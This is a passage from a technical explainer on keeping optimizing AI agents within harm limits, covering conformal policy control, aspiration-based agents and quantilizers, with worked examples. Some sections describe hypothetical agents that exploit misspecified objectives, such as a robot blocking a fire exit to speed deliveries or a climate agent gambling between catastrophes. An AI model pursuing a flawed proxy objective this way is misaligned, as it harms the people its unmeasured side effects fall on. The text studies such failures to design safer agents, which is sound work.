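Conformal policy control combines the cautious search with importance weighting. For each β, the operator gives each record i a weight wᵢ, which is the capped policy's probability of that action divided by the probability under the policy that produced the record. If hᵢ is the harm in the record and w_max is the largest weight that any action could have, the test is

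(Σ wᵢ hᵢ + w_max B)/(Σ wᵢ + w_max) ≤ τ.

The terms with w_max are a safety margin in case the next answer is both as harmful as possible and of the kind the new policy favours most.

A log of 100 answers from the medical assistant might contain 90 referrals, 8 pieces of advice and 2 doses. Each dose has a harm of 1. At β = 2, each referral has a weight of 0.37, and each piece of advice or dose has a weight of 6.7. The estimated harm is 0.13 without the reserve and 0.19 with it, calculated as (13.3 + 6.7)/106.7. For a limit of 0.10, the search stops at β = 0.53, where the assistant gives advice 28% of the time and recommends a dose 7% of the time.

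The next table gives the true cost of the policy that the operator would choose if the log contained more or fewer doses, with the number of pieces of advice fixed at 8.

| Doses in the log | Chance | True cost, no reserve | True cost, with reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 4 or more | 14% | 0.05 or less | 0.04 or less |
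| Average | | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Without the reserve, an operator whose log happens to contain no doses would run the optimised policy, which recommends a dose 60% of the time. Such logs account for almost half of the average cost of 0.18. The reserve lowers the average to 0.09, which is within the limit.

A reserve also requires a minimum amount of data. Even if no record shows harm, the weights must add up to at least w_max (1 − τ)/τ when B = 1. With a limit of one harmful answer in a thousand, the fallback needs 999 harmless records to pass, and a policy whose largest weight is 6.7 needs about 6,700. The agent needs more data the further it moves from the fallback and the lower the limit on harm.

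### What the theorem guarantees

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected cost of the chosen policy is at most

τ + max(τ, B − τ) × ε,

where ε is the expected relative change in the chosen β when the operator replaces one record with another. If B = 1, τ = 0.10 and replacing a record changes β by 2% on average, the bound is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.118.

The proof requires the policy to change smoothly with β, which capping ensures. If β doubles, the capped value of each action grows by a factor between 1 and 2, and so does their total ψ. Each action's probability is its capped value divided by ψ, so it changes by at most a factor of 2. This smoothness is a property of the agent's own policy, whereas in the original problem the operator would have to assume that harm varies smoothly with the setting, which depends on the world.

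The stability of β depends on the data. In the log of 100 answers, replacing a single dose with a referral can raise β from 1.0 to 4.5. With thousands of records, one replacement would usually change β much less. The theorem doesn't give the size of ε for a particular application. For conformal risk control with a known limit on how fast harm changes, Prinster and colleagues show how to calculate the possible instability and lower the target to compensate. They say an analogous result holds for policy control.

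The theorem also assumes that the fallback's true expected harm is within the limit, that harms lie between 0 and B, and that both policies can take the same actions. To help meet the last condition, the operator can add a tiny share of the fallback to the optimised policy. The fallback must also pass its own test, including the reserve. In a log of 100 answers with a limit of 0.10, this allows at most nine harmful ones. If the fallback fails, the algorithm keeps running it, but the theorem's conditions no longer hold.

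The optimised policy can come from any training method. The operator only has to keep the calibration records separate from the training data and be able to calculate the probability each policy assigns to an answer.

#### Exact weights and practical ones

The theorem applies to exact weights, which are impossible to compute after the agent has had many rounds of improvement. Each round's policy depends on data from earlier rounds, so the order of the records matters. An exact weight sums over every order in which the records could have arrived, and twenty records have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders.

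In practice, the algorithm treats all the records as independent draws from one mixture of the past policies, in proportion to how many records each produced. The resulting weight is exact if every record came from the same fallback. In later rounds it is approximate, and the theorem doesn't bound the error.

The algorithm also estimates two other quantities, ψ and w_max, from samples. It estimates ψ by drawing answers from one of the policies, because a language model has too many possible answers to sum over. It sets w_max to the largest weight among a set of sampled answers. A rarer answer missing from that set could have a larger weight, which would make the reserve too small. The proof doesn't cover these approximations, but the experiments test whether they work.

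### Drawing answers from the capped policy

The agent can follow the capped policy without ever calculating its probabilities. It uses *rejection sampling*, in which it draws an answer from the optimised policy and keeps it with probability

min(1, β π0(a)/π*(a)).

If it rejects the answer, it draws again. At β = 2, the medical assistant accepts every referral, 53% of the advice and 7% of the doses. Overall, it accepts a fraction ψ = 0.30 of the draws, so it needs about 3.3 draws per answer on average.

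It could also draw from the fallback and keep each answer with probability min(1, π*(a)/(β π0(a))). This keeps a share ψ/β of the draws, or 15% in the example. Drawing from the fallback is therefore less efficient than drawing from the optimised policy when β is above 1, and more efficient when β is below 1.

Adjusting caution this way takes computing time rather than training. To change the limit, the operator can recalibrate β and reuse the same two policies. For a language model, though, each rejected draw is a complete answer that someone has paid to generate.

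### Experiments

#### Medical answers

The first experiment tests the cautious search on a task that has no policy to control. Prinster and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had then marked each claim as true or false by comparing it with a reference answer. The algorithm removes claims to which the model assigns low confidence, and the harm is the share of the remaining claims that are false.

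A stricter cut-off can increase the share of claims that are false. If an answer contains three true claims and one false one, 25% of its claims are false. Removing two of the true claims raises this to 50%.

The experiments used 20 limits between 0.5% and 10%, with 70% of the data for calibration and 25 random splits. The cautious search stayed at or below the limit each time. It kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. One used the case-by-case replacement of harms. The other, Learn Then Test, has to be more cautious because it offers a stronger guarantee, that the chosen cut-off itself is probably within the limit.

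The theorem for this setting assumes that a small change in the cut-off changes each harm only slightly. The theorem doesn't apply to this experiment, because the share of false claims jumps whenever the cut-off passes a claim, but the results still support the method. The marks also measure agreement with a reference answer, which another language model sometimes wrote, rather than medical accuracy.

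#### Choosing what to learn from

In the second experiment, an agent chose which records to learn from to predict a robot arm's position, the noise from an aircraft wing or people's use of healthcare. The optimised policy favoured records the model was most uncertain about. Prinster and colleagues made unusual records likely to be infeasible, so this policy tended to choose infeasible ones. The fallback was the distribution that had supplied the initial data, and it favoured typical records.

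Conformal policy control kept infeasible choices within a 20% limit on all three data sets while the prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without any control. Part of this advantage may come from the experiment's design, because infeasible records had noisier labels and so were worse to learn from.

The agent started with 48 records, only about ten of them for calibration, and made ten further choices. The method can evidently work with very little data, but the reserve then takes up much of the 20% allowance. With ten equally weighted records, the reserve alone takes up 1/11, or about 9 percentage points.

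#### Designing sequences

The third experiment imitates protein design. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 letters from an alphabet of 32. Each sequence was scored on how well it contained four hidden patterns, and was infeasible if it included certain pairs of neighbouring letters. The fallback was a model trained on improvements found by a genetic algorithm, which breeds and mutates good sequences. Prinster and colleagues then trained the model over 20 rounds to prefer higher-scoring sequences. They deliberately chose a training method that earlier work had found to produce many infeasible proposals.

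Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. Conformal policy control kept it near the chosen limit while the scores continued to improve. Moderate control gave slightly better results than none, probably because the model wasted fewer tests on infeasible sequences.

"Moderate" here means a limit above 60%. That might suit a laboratory where an infeasible design wastes only a test, but it would be unacceptable for a medical assistant. The result is evidence that the benefits of some control can make up for its drawbacks when harm is mostly wasted effort, but it doesn't show that strict safety has no drawbacks.

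#### Comparison with standard constrained optimisation

An appendix compares the method with constrained Bayesian optimisation, which fits one model to the score and another to the constraint, then uses both to choose the next point to test. The task was to find the highest point of a function of two variables without knowing which points were feasible. The fallback chose points that were mostly feasible but far from the best one.

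Prinster and colleagues set a limit of 40% and tried the standard method at three levels of randomness, and it exceeded the limit at all three. Less randomness seemed to reduce violations slightly in the early rounds, but the method doesn't provide a way to calculate which level would meet the 40% limit. An operator would have to find a suitable level by trial and error, and the trials could break the limit.

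When the same method served as the optimised policy and was capped, violations stayed well below 40% and scores were similar or slightly better. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since only the capped version received the limit as an input, but it does show that the two approaches can work together. Staying well below the limit also means the agent left part of its allowance unused.

### Averages over logs and contexts

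The guarantee holds on average over both the calibration data and the next case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains for conformal risk control. In the medical assistant's table, the average cost is 0.09, but 13% of logs lead to a policy with a cost of 0.18. An operator who calibrates once a year may have one of these logs and exceed the limit all year. Recalibrating often with new data reduces this risk. An operator who calibrates only once may prefer a guarantee that holds with high probability for the chosen policy, although it would usually permit less exploration.

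The guarantee also averages over contexts, so it can hold even when results are poor for one group. Prinster and colleagues consider it suitable for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about whether one action is safe for one person. Calibrating separately for each group of patients would help, but each group would then need enough records to cover its own reserve.

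Like the ranking rule, this method requires a stable mix of contexts. Importance weighting corrects for the change in the agent's behaviour, which is known exactly, but not for a change in who asks the questions. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring for such shifts and recalibrating, or accepting some excess over the limit.

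## Hitting a target value exactly

Some tasks call for a specific amount of something rather than a limit on it. A household that eats 21 apples a week wants its robot butler to bring home about 21, and too many are as unwelcome as too few. Such a task has an equality constraint, which requires the expected total of some quantity over an episode to equal a chosen target.

Heitzig (2024) collects work on agents with such goals, called *aspirations*, in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*. The motive is distrust of maximisation. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* that an agent that maximises a badly specified objective can get a high score in an unintended way, often through extreme or nonsensical actions. Asking for "at least 21 apples" doesn't solve this, because an agent that buys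 every apple in town also meets that goal.

### Which targets are attainable

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, begin with the lowest and highest expected totals that any policy can reach. The agent finds both by working backwards from the last step. No policy can meet a target E outside this range. Inside it, an episode-level mixture can, if the agent runs the maximising policy with probability

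p = (E − lowest)/(highest − lowest)

and the minimising policy otherwise. This is the two-policy weight with a target in place of the threshold. For an expected return of exactly 68, the warehouse robot can mix the slow policy's 60 with the fast policy's 100, and the weight on fast is 8/40, or 0.2, as before.

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer think this method would be catastrophic for safety. Their example is an agent that must restore the pre-industrial climate, as measured by global mean temperature. It could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the probabilities set so that the expected temperature exactly equals the target.

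Tossing the coin at every step doesn't help much. Some fixed probability gives the right expected total, but it is hard to calculate because the expected total isn't linear in the probability. The agent would also still take an extreme action at every step.

### The basic algorithm

The algorithm of Heitzig, Dima and Fischer lets the agent take moderate actions and still meet the target. Let lo(s) and hi(s) be the lowest and highest expected totals attainable from state s onwards, and lo(s, a) and hi(s, a) the same after taking action a there. In state s with aspiration E(s), the agent does the following:

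1. It gives each action an aspiration E(s, a). This is E(s) if the action's range contains it, and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
2. It picks any action a− whose aspiration is at most E(s), and any action a+ whose aspiration is at least E(s).
3. It takes a+ with probability p = (E(s) − E(s, a−))/(E(s, a+) − E(s, a−)), and a− otherwise. If the two aspirations are equal, any probability will do.
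4. It works out how far up its range the chosen action's aspiration lies: λ = (E(s, a) − lo(s, a))/(hi(s, a) − lo(s, a)).
5. In the next state s′, it sets the new aspiration equally far up that state's range: E(s′) = lo(s′) + λ(hi(s′) − lo(s′)).

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer illustrate this with a two-step shopping trip. The agent can stay at home, walk to the market or take a bus that arrives before closing time on two days out of three. At the market it can buy three or six apples. The target is 2.5 apples.

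| First action | Chance of reaching the market | Range of expected apples | Aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 |
| Take the bus | 2/3 | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Walk | 1 | 3 to 6 | 3 |

If the agent picks staying and walking as its two actions, it walks with probability 2.5/3 = 5/6. Its aspiration at the market is then 3, the bottom of the market's range, so it buys three apples. The expected total is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

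If the agent picks the bus and staying at home as its two actions, it takes the bus with certainty, because the aspiration for the bus equals the target. The value 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so the aspiration at the market is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. There the agent buys six apples with probability 1/4 and three otherwise. Since it reaches the market two times in three, the expected total is again 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

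### Why the expectation is exact

The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. In a final state the total still to come is 0, and so is the only attainable aspiration. Now suppose the agent meets its aspiration in every later state. Let P(s′) be the probability that action a leads to s′, and δ(s′) the expected gain on the way there. After action a, the expected total is

Σ P(s′) [δ(s′) + lo(s′) + λ(hi(s′) − lo(s′))].

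Because λ is the same for every s′, the sum splits into two parts:

(1 − λ) Σ P(s′)[δ(s′) + lo(s′)] + λ Σ P(s′)[δ(s′) + hi(s′)] = (1 − λ) lo(s, a) + λ hi(s, a) = E(s, a).

So each action meets its aspiration. The draw in step 3 gives (1 − p) E(s, a−) + p E(s, a+), which equals E(s) by the choice of p. The agent therefore also meets its aspiration one step earlier, and the same argument applies to every step back to the start. The argument assumes a finite number of states, no way to return to an earlier state, an attainable first target and a correct model of the environment.

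Step 5 doesn't use the amount the agent has already received. Subtracting that amount from the target can make the agent miss the target on average, though it seems more natural. On the bus the agent receives nothing, so its target at the market would still be 2.5. The closest it can get is three apples, so the expected total over all trips would be only 2/3 × 3 = 2. Rescaling raises the target to 3.75 to make up for the days when the bus is late.

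### Using the freedom to choose

The mixture can combine any action whose expected return is above the target with any action whose expected return is below it, so neither has to be the one a maximiser would choose. Suppose the warehouse robot treats its three policies as three possible actions at the start of a shift. It can reach an expected return of 68 by choosing the careful policy with probability 8/30 and the slow policy otherwise. This causes 0.069 expected collisions, compared with 0.10 for the mixture of fast and slow.

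The choice also affects how much the total varies. All three of these methods bring home 2.5 apples on average:

| Method | No apples | Three apples | Six apples | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise or minimise | 58% | 0% | 42% | 8.75 |
| Take the bus | 33% | 50% | 17% | 4.25 |
| Stay or walk | 17% | 83% | 0% | 1.25 |

As a simple way to reduce variance, Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions whose aspirations are close to the current one. Here the rule wrongly favours the bus, whose aspiration is exactly 2.5, even though the bus has more than three times the variance of staying or walking. The rule accounts only for the agent's own coin toss, not for the chance that the bus is late. Dima and colleagues also give a formula for the variance over the rest of the episode, but to use it the agent must work out how it will behave later.

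Other short-sighted rules go wrong too. Suppose an agent has seven days to build up a stock of 14 apples, and can pick or eat up to six a day. If a rule keeps each day's aspiration as close as possible to the middle of the chosen action's range, the agent picks six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third and none after that. If a rule instead keeps each day's change in the stock small relative to what is possible, the agent does nothing for four days, then picks two, six and six. Both rules were meant to avoid extreme actions, but under each one the agent picks the maximum on two days.

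Dima and colleagues therefore propose criteria that account for future states. One is a state's *disordering potential*, which is how unpredictable the agent could make the future from that state, measured by entropy. If each action has only one possible result, this is the logarithm of the number of action sequences available to the agent. Keeping it low steers the agent away from states where a malfunction could do a lot of damage. Another criterion measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks. The fallback could serve as this default.

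They advise against minimising any of these scores outright, since that would bring back the problem of maximising a flawed objective. Instead, the agent draws its candidate actions at random, giving lower probabilities to actions with worse scores. They note that this resembles quantilizers, which pick at random from the better part of a set of ordinary actions.

#### Where extreme behaviour can return

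The algorithm can still produce extreme behaviour. If the target lies outside an action's range, step 1 moves the aspiration to one end of that range. An agent that takes this action then behaves like a maximiser or minimiser for the rest of the episode, as when the agent in the shopping trip walks and then buys as little as it can.

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer suggest defining the ranges by two moderate policies rather than by the maximiser and the minimiser. The agent then stays between the two moderate policies, but it can only meet targets that lie between their totals.

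Another option is to rescale the target into every action's range, even when it already fits. This avoids extremes but adds needless variation. Suppose the agent can buy at most one apple a day for two days and wants one in total. Buying none on the first day would set its aspiration for the total to 0.5, and buying one would set it to 1.5. The agent would toss a fair coin on both days and end up with no apples or two apples a quarter of the time each. Under the original rule, it buys exactly one.

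### Target intervals

A household that wants 21 apples probably doesn't mind getting 20 or 22, so the algorithm can aim for an interval, such as 19 to 23. The agent gives each action the closest interval that fits in that action's range and is no wider than the current one, then uses the midpoints to set its probabilities. Without the limit on width, a mixture of the intervals could extend beyond the target interval. Aiming for an interval makes many more policies acceptable, which leaves more room for safety criteria.

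An interval is also a better goal than an exact value when the quantity is harm. A target of exactly 0.10 expected collisions would force the robot to reject a safer policy that earned just as much reward. The usual upper limit on expected collisions is an interval, from the lowest attainable value up to 0.10.

A target interval that reaches up to the highest attainable total sets only a minimum. Dima and colleagues point out that the agent may still avoid maximising, because the interval can shrink from step to step and lose its upper end.

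### Several quantities at once

Suppose the warehouse operator wants an expected return of exactly 75 and exactly 0.10 expected collisions. No mixture of just two of the robot's policies gives both, but a mixture of all three does, with weights of 9.6% on fast, 37.2% on careful and 53.2% on slow.

Dima and colleagues extend the basic algorithm to any number of quantities, d. The totals attainable from a state then form a d-dimensional solid, which may have a huge number of corners. To keep the problem manageable, they replace it with a *simplex*, the d-dimensional solid with the fewest corners, d + 1. This is a line segment for one quantity, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three. Each corner represents the expected totals of one *reference policy*.

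Every point in a simplex is a weighted average of its corners in exactly one way. These weights replace the λ used for a single quantity. After choosing an action, the agent finds the weights that describe its aspiration and applies them to the corners of the next state's simplex. As with λ, the expectation stays exact because the weights are the same whichever state comes next.

To choose an action, the agent picks one candidate freely and then, for each corner, picks another that can pull the expected totals towards that corner. A linear program finds probabilities that keep the expected totals on target while making the freely chosen action as likely as possible. With one quantity, the agent mixes the free choice with a single action that counteracts it.

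The goal can also be a region. For example, the agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any combination of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent carries a copy of the region to the next simplex and shrinks it until it fits. If the original region overlaps the starting simplex, the algorithm guarantees that the expected totals fall inside the region. In addition to the conditions for a single quantity, the construction assumes that no simplex is flat.

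The operator still needs suitable reference policies. Dima and colleagues' method picks an attainable point in the target region and looks for policies whose totals lie in different directions around it, until the totals enclose the point. They have not proved how long this takes. In simulations with ten steps and 1,000 environments for each number of quantities d from one to eight, the method tried fewer than 2d + 1 policies on average. These environments were small random trees, so the figure may not hold for more structured problems.

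Preparing an episode takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. After that, if the target region is a simplex, the time to choose each action grows in proportion to the number of actions and at most with the fourth power of d, but doesn't depend on the number of states.

### Learning to hit a target

This assumes the agent can calculate the attainable ranges. Heitzig's project first tried to learn them with *Q-learning*, in which an agent estimates the value of each action from experience. Ordinary Q-learning moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the highest estimated value in the next state. The simplest adaptation replaces that highest value with one a fixed fraction of the way from the lowest to the highest.

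In *bandit* problems, where actions affect the reward but not what happens next, the expected total rose linearly with this fraction, so the operator could set the fraction to hit a target. In a simulated boat race, the relationship looked quadratic, and no simple formula gave the right fraction.

A more ambitious version learned the attainable ranges and passed rescaled aspirations from step to step. It also did well in bandits but was unstable in harder environments. Rescaling requires accurate value estimates, whereas maximising only requires estimates that rank the actions correctly. Early in training the estimates were too low, so the agent took maximising actions to try to reach its target. Subtracting the rewards received gave more stable results.

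Learning the two ends of the range separately worked better. In the boat race and a repeated bandit, both policies settled within 100,000 steps, but their value estimates were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling did as well as subtraction. In an empty grid where the agent had to find the exit, the method still performed poorly. This was a two-month internship project by a newcomer to reinforcement learning, so the failures may reflect the implementation more than the idea. Dima and colleagues later reported that using a single quantity looked viable in preliminary experiments, but gave no figures.

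A more common way to learn to hit a target is a *decision transformer*, a neural network trained on recorded episodes to predict which action goes with a given total reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simpler network of the same kind. The operator names a target return, takes the predicted action, subtracts the reward from the target and repeats. This is the subtraction method, with no guarantee that the remaining target is attainable.

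According to the survey, such networks can also choose badly when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a risky action earned 100 in a few recorded episodes and nothing in the rest, while a safe one always earned 60. A network given a target of 100 will choose the risky action, even if that action averages only 20.

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested decision transformers that take a target for cost as well as for return. Depending on the task and the trained network, the actual cost was above the target, far below it, or above it for some targets and below it for others. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the problem to the network's design, in which the target return has very little influence on the chosen action. Their version processes the target separately and comes much closer to it, but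 still lacks the exactness of planning.

### Extremes that cancel out

Meeting a target exactly in expectation guarantees nothing about a single episode. The agent that takes the bus comes home with nothing on a third of its trips. This is tolerable for weekly shopping, because surpluses cover shortages, but not for controlling the climate, where extreme warming can't make up for an ice age.

The operator can limit extreme outcomes by treating their occurrence as another quantity to constrain. Dima and colleagues show that an aspiration can set a maximum probability for each of several undesirable final states. For example, the operator could require the climate agent to keep the probability of ending more than one degree from the target below 1%. The agent's coin toss between two catastrophes would violate this limit, since it always ends in one of them. This method only works if the state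 records the temperature and the operator thinks of the extreme outcome in advance.

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, object to averages for a related reason. A policy can meet a limit on expected cost at the start and still behave unacceptably after some histories, because other histories offset the harm. Gan and Mandal therefore require the expected remaining cost after every possible history to stay within a limit that depends on the current state. Their algorithm also passes an exact target for reward and cost from step to step, but it only allows targets from which the agent can keep meeting these limits.

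The target also acts as a memory. In one of Gan and Mandal's examples, an episode starts in one of two states with equal probability. The limit on remaining cost is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Both lead to the same third state, where the only rewarding action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. A policy that depends only on the current state can never take that action, because the episode might have started in the state with a limit of 0. Gan and Mandal's agent carries a different target from each starting state, so it can take the action when the limit allows. They also prove that finding even a nearly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, while their method finds a nearly optimal one with memory in reasonable time if the operator accepts very small violations of the limits.

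### When the model is wrong

The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the agent's model. Suppose the bus arrives in time on only half of days, rather than the two-thirds the model assumes. The agent still aims for 3.75 apples at the market, but the expected total drops from 2.5 to 1.875. The agent that stays or walks is unaffected because it doesn't use the bus. An operator who doubts part of the model can therefore choose a policy that hits the target without relying on that part.

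Rescaling can't correct such errors within an episode, because it ignores what the agent has already received. Suppose an agent gathering 14 apples over a week expects to pick six on the first day but finds only five. If it subtracts what it has, it looks for the missing apple later, whereas if it rescales, it carries on as though it had six. Rescaling is therefore exact only with a good model. Subtraction is less sensitive to a bad one, which probably explains its better results in the learning experiments.

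In an example from Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, a household can correct errors between episodes by adjusting the target. It wants a reserve of five apples, so each week it asks for 21 + (5 − x), where x is the number left. If the agent brings two too few this week, next week's target is two higher.

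## Harms that the constraint does not measure

Suppose the fast policy saves time by leaving pallets in front of a fire exit. The operator counts only collisions, so the calculation leaves out the blocked exit. A weight of 0.2 on the fast policy keeps expected collisions at 0.10, but pallets block the exit on every fast shift, or about 200 shifts in a thousand.

If the unmeasured harm is u\* under the optimised policy and u0 under the fallback, an episode-level mixture causes

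w u\* + (1 − w) u0.

The same formula gives the probability of the harm, but the operator chose w to limit the constrained quantity instead. If the optimised policy is certain to cause the harm, the mixture causes it with probability at least w, however safe the fallback is. Reducing the risk to one in a million would require a w of at most one in a million, which is practically the same as always running the robot slow.

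Better mixing rules can make this worse, because they use the collision allowance more efficiently and run the slow policy less often. The rule that ranks shifts by risk runs the fast policy, and so blocks the exit, on 70% of them. If the careful policy also blocks the exit, a mixture of the careful and slow policies blocks it on 5/7 of shifts. A step-level mixture can also cause a harm that neither policy causes alone, as in the pillar example.

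### Why optimisation can make unmeasured harm worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a reason to expect the optimised policy to do badly on whatever the operator left out. In its model, people care about several features of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature means less of another.

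Suppose the robot can spend each minute either delivering goods or keeping exits clear, and only deliveries add to its score. Moving a minute from exits to deliveries always raises the score, so the optimiser moves every minute to deliveries. In the model, if optimisation converges, every feature missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. The loss can be arbitrarily large if people care enough about those features.

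The result depends on the trade-off. In *VojtaKovarik's Shortform*, VojtaKovarik objects that the model assumes more of any desirable feature always takes more resources, which he thinks almost never holds. A clear floor, for instance, might make the robot both faster and safer, and an optimiser would keep the exits clear even if nothing required it to. *Against Proxy Optimization* disputes the condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give for such failures and proposes two others, but VojtaKovarik says it relies on the same assumption. The model therefore shows how u\* could be close to its maximum but doesn't show that it usually is.

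*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Gao and co-authors trained agents on a simplified reward and tracked a "real" one. The real reward roughly followed a downward-opening parabola as the agent moved away from its starting policy. If the real reward rises before it falls, some optimisation helps and too much hurts. A mixture that picks either the fallback or the optimised policy for each episode misses the peak, because its expected real reward is a weighted average of theirs. If the fallback has a real reward of 0 and the optimised policy has −50, giving the optimised policy a weight of 0.2 yields −10, even if some moderate policy would have earned a positive amount.

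### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit harms that nobody has listed. Her paper *Quantilizers*, which she presented at a 2016 workshop, replaces the maximiser with an agent that picks at random from the higher-scoring part of a trusted distribution of actions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, summarised the paper in *New paper* (2015).

A *q-quantilizer* starts from a *base distribution* D over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, the operator's score for them, and samples from D restricted to the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of D's probability. If the cut-off falls partway through an action's probability, only the part above the cut-off counts.

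Suppose the base is the medical assistant's cautious policy, which gives 90% referrals, 8% advice and 2% doses, and the operator scores these answers 0, 5 and 10. The top 10% of answers by score then contains all the doses and advice, so a 0.1-quantilizer recommends a dose 20% of the time and gives advice 80% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 1 copies the base, and one with q = 0.02 always recommends a dose.

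#### The bound and its proof

A quantilizer discards part of the base distribution and divides what remains by q. Its probability for any action is therefore at most

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let g(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by g(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) g(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) g(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base's. The operator doesn't need to know the harm function g, because the argument doesn't depend on its values. If the base causes some disaster once in a million draws and q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes it at most once in ten thousand.

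The limit on a quantilizer's expected cost, 1/q times that of the base distribution, is guaranteed only if the cost is never negative. If harms counted as positive costs and benefits as negative ones, the base might have a cost of 1 half the time and −1 the other half, for an average of zero. A quantilizer might select only from the harmful half, giving an expected cost of 1 when the supposed limit is zero.

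#### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any strategy that satisfies this bound for every non-negative cost function. For each action a, one of those functions assigns a cost of 1 to a and 0 to everything else. To satisfy the bound for that function, a strategy can take a with probability at most D(a)/q, which is 1/q times its probability under the base distribution.

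The best strategy under these caps gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then does the same for the next action, until the probabilities add up to 1. This is the fractional knapsack problem again, and the resulting strategy is the quantilizer.

The operator still has to choose q. If the base's expected unmeasured harm is at most C, on the same scale as utility, then a q-quantilizer's expected unmeasured harm is at most C/q. Its expected utility minus that harm is therefore at least its expected utility minus C/q.

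| q | Expected utility | Guaranteed value, C = 0.05 | Guaranteed value, C = 0.3 | Guaranteed value, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the base) | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 5.5 | 3 | −4 |
| 0.02 (always dose) | 10 | 7.5 | −5 | −40 |

The best choice moves from optimising to quantilizing to copying as C grows. The post *When to use quantilization* finds a similar pattern. Quantilizing is best if some fairly common actions do much better than the base's average, as advice does here. Otherwise, copying the base is usually best. When the best actions become ever rarer, full optimisation means letting q shrink towards zero, so C/q grows without limit. The post rules out optimising in that setting unless utility grows even faster than C/q, a case it calls pathological.

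### Caps and plain mixtures

Conformal policy control gives a bound of the same form. Its capped policy is at most β/ψ times as likely as the fallback to take any given action, where ψ is the sum of the capped values. Any non-negative harm is therefore at most β/ψ times the fallback's. For the medical assistant at β = 2, β/ψ is 6.7.

In this example, the capped policy is a quantilizer with q = 0.15. Both give advice and recommend doses 6.7 times as often as the safe policy does, and otherwise refer the patient. In general, a capped policy follows the optimised policy's probabilities, while a quantilizer gives the best actions as much probability as its factor allows, so the capped policy may get less reward for the same factor. The operator also chooses β from data on measured harm, and that choice determines the factor for unmeasured harm. An operator who wants this factor below 5, say,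 must set a separate limit on β/ψ.

For a plain mixture, the ratio to the fallback is

w π\*(a)/π0(a) + 1 − w.

If the optimised policy never takes an action more than M times as often as the fallback, unmeasured harm is at most wM + 1 − w times the fallback's. The medical assistant has M = 30, so w = 0.2 gives a factor of 6.8, about the same as the cap at β = 2. The slow warehouse robot never blocks the exit, so M is infinite and there is no bound. A cap or a quantilizer would keep the probability of blocking the exit at zero, but would also prevent the robot from running at full speed.

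A mixture does stay close to its fallback in *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes. The distance between a mixture and its fallback is never more than w. This kind of closeness is a poor safeguard, however. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent maximises reward subject to a limit on total variation distance, the only actions whose probability increases are those that maximise reward. When the reward is flawed, these are the actions the operator worries about. The result holds even when the base is the trusted policy itself.

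### What the base distribution has to provide

The quantilizer's bound multiplies the base's harm, so it is useful only if that harm is small. If people block the fire exit on 5% of shifts, a 0.01-quantilizer has a bound of 500%, which excludes nothing. If blocking the exit also speeds up deliveries, those shifts rank highest and the quantilizer blocks the exit every time. *When to use quantilization* defends the assumption of a low-harm base by arguing that people may forget to list some failures, but ought not to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This is plausible for errors that people notice, but less so for habits whose harm shows up years later or falls on someone else.

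The operator also can't establish a tiny harm rate from a short record. If the base causes a disaster once in a million draws, there is a 37% chance that a million draws contain none. A 0.01-quantilizer that ranks the disastrous action highest would cause one every ten thousand draws on average. Even a long log doesn't help with a harm nobody has thought of, because the log doesn't record it. The operator needs some other reason to trust the base, such as people having acted this way for decades without catastrophe.

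An unlikely disaster can also have a high expected cost. If the one-in-a-million disaster costs a billion euros, the expected loss per draw is 1,000 euros for the base and could be 100,000 euros for the quantilizer. The bound still holds, since it applies to expected cost, but an operator who looks only at the probability of one in ten thousand might wrongly think the risk acceptable.

#### Compounding over steps

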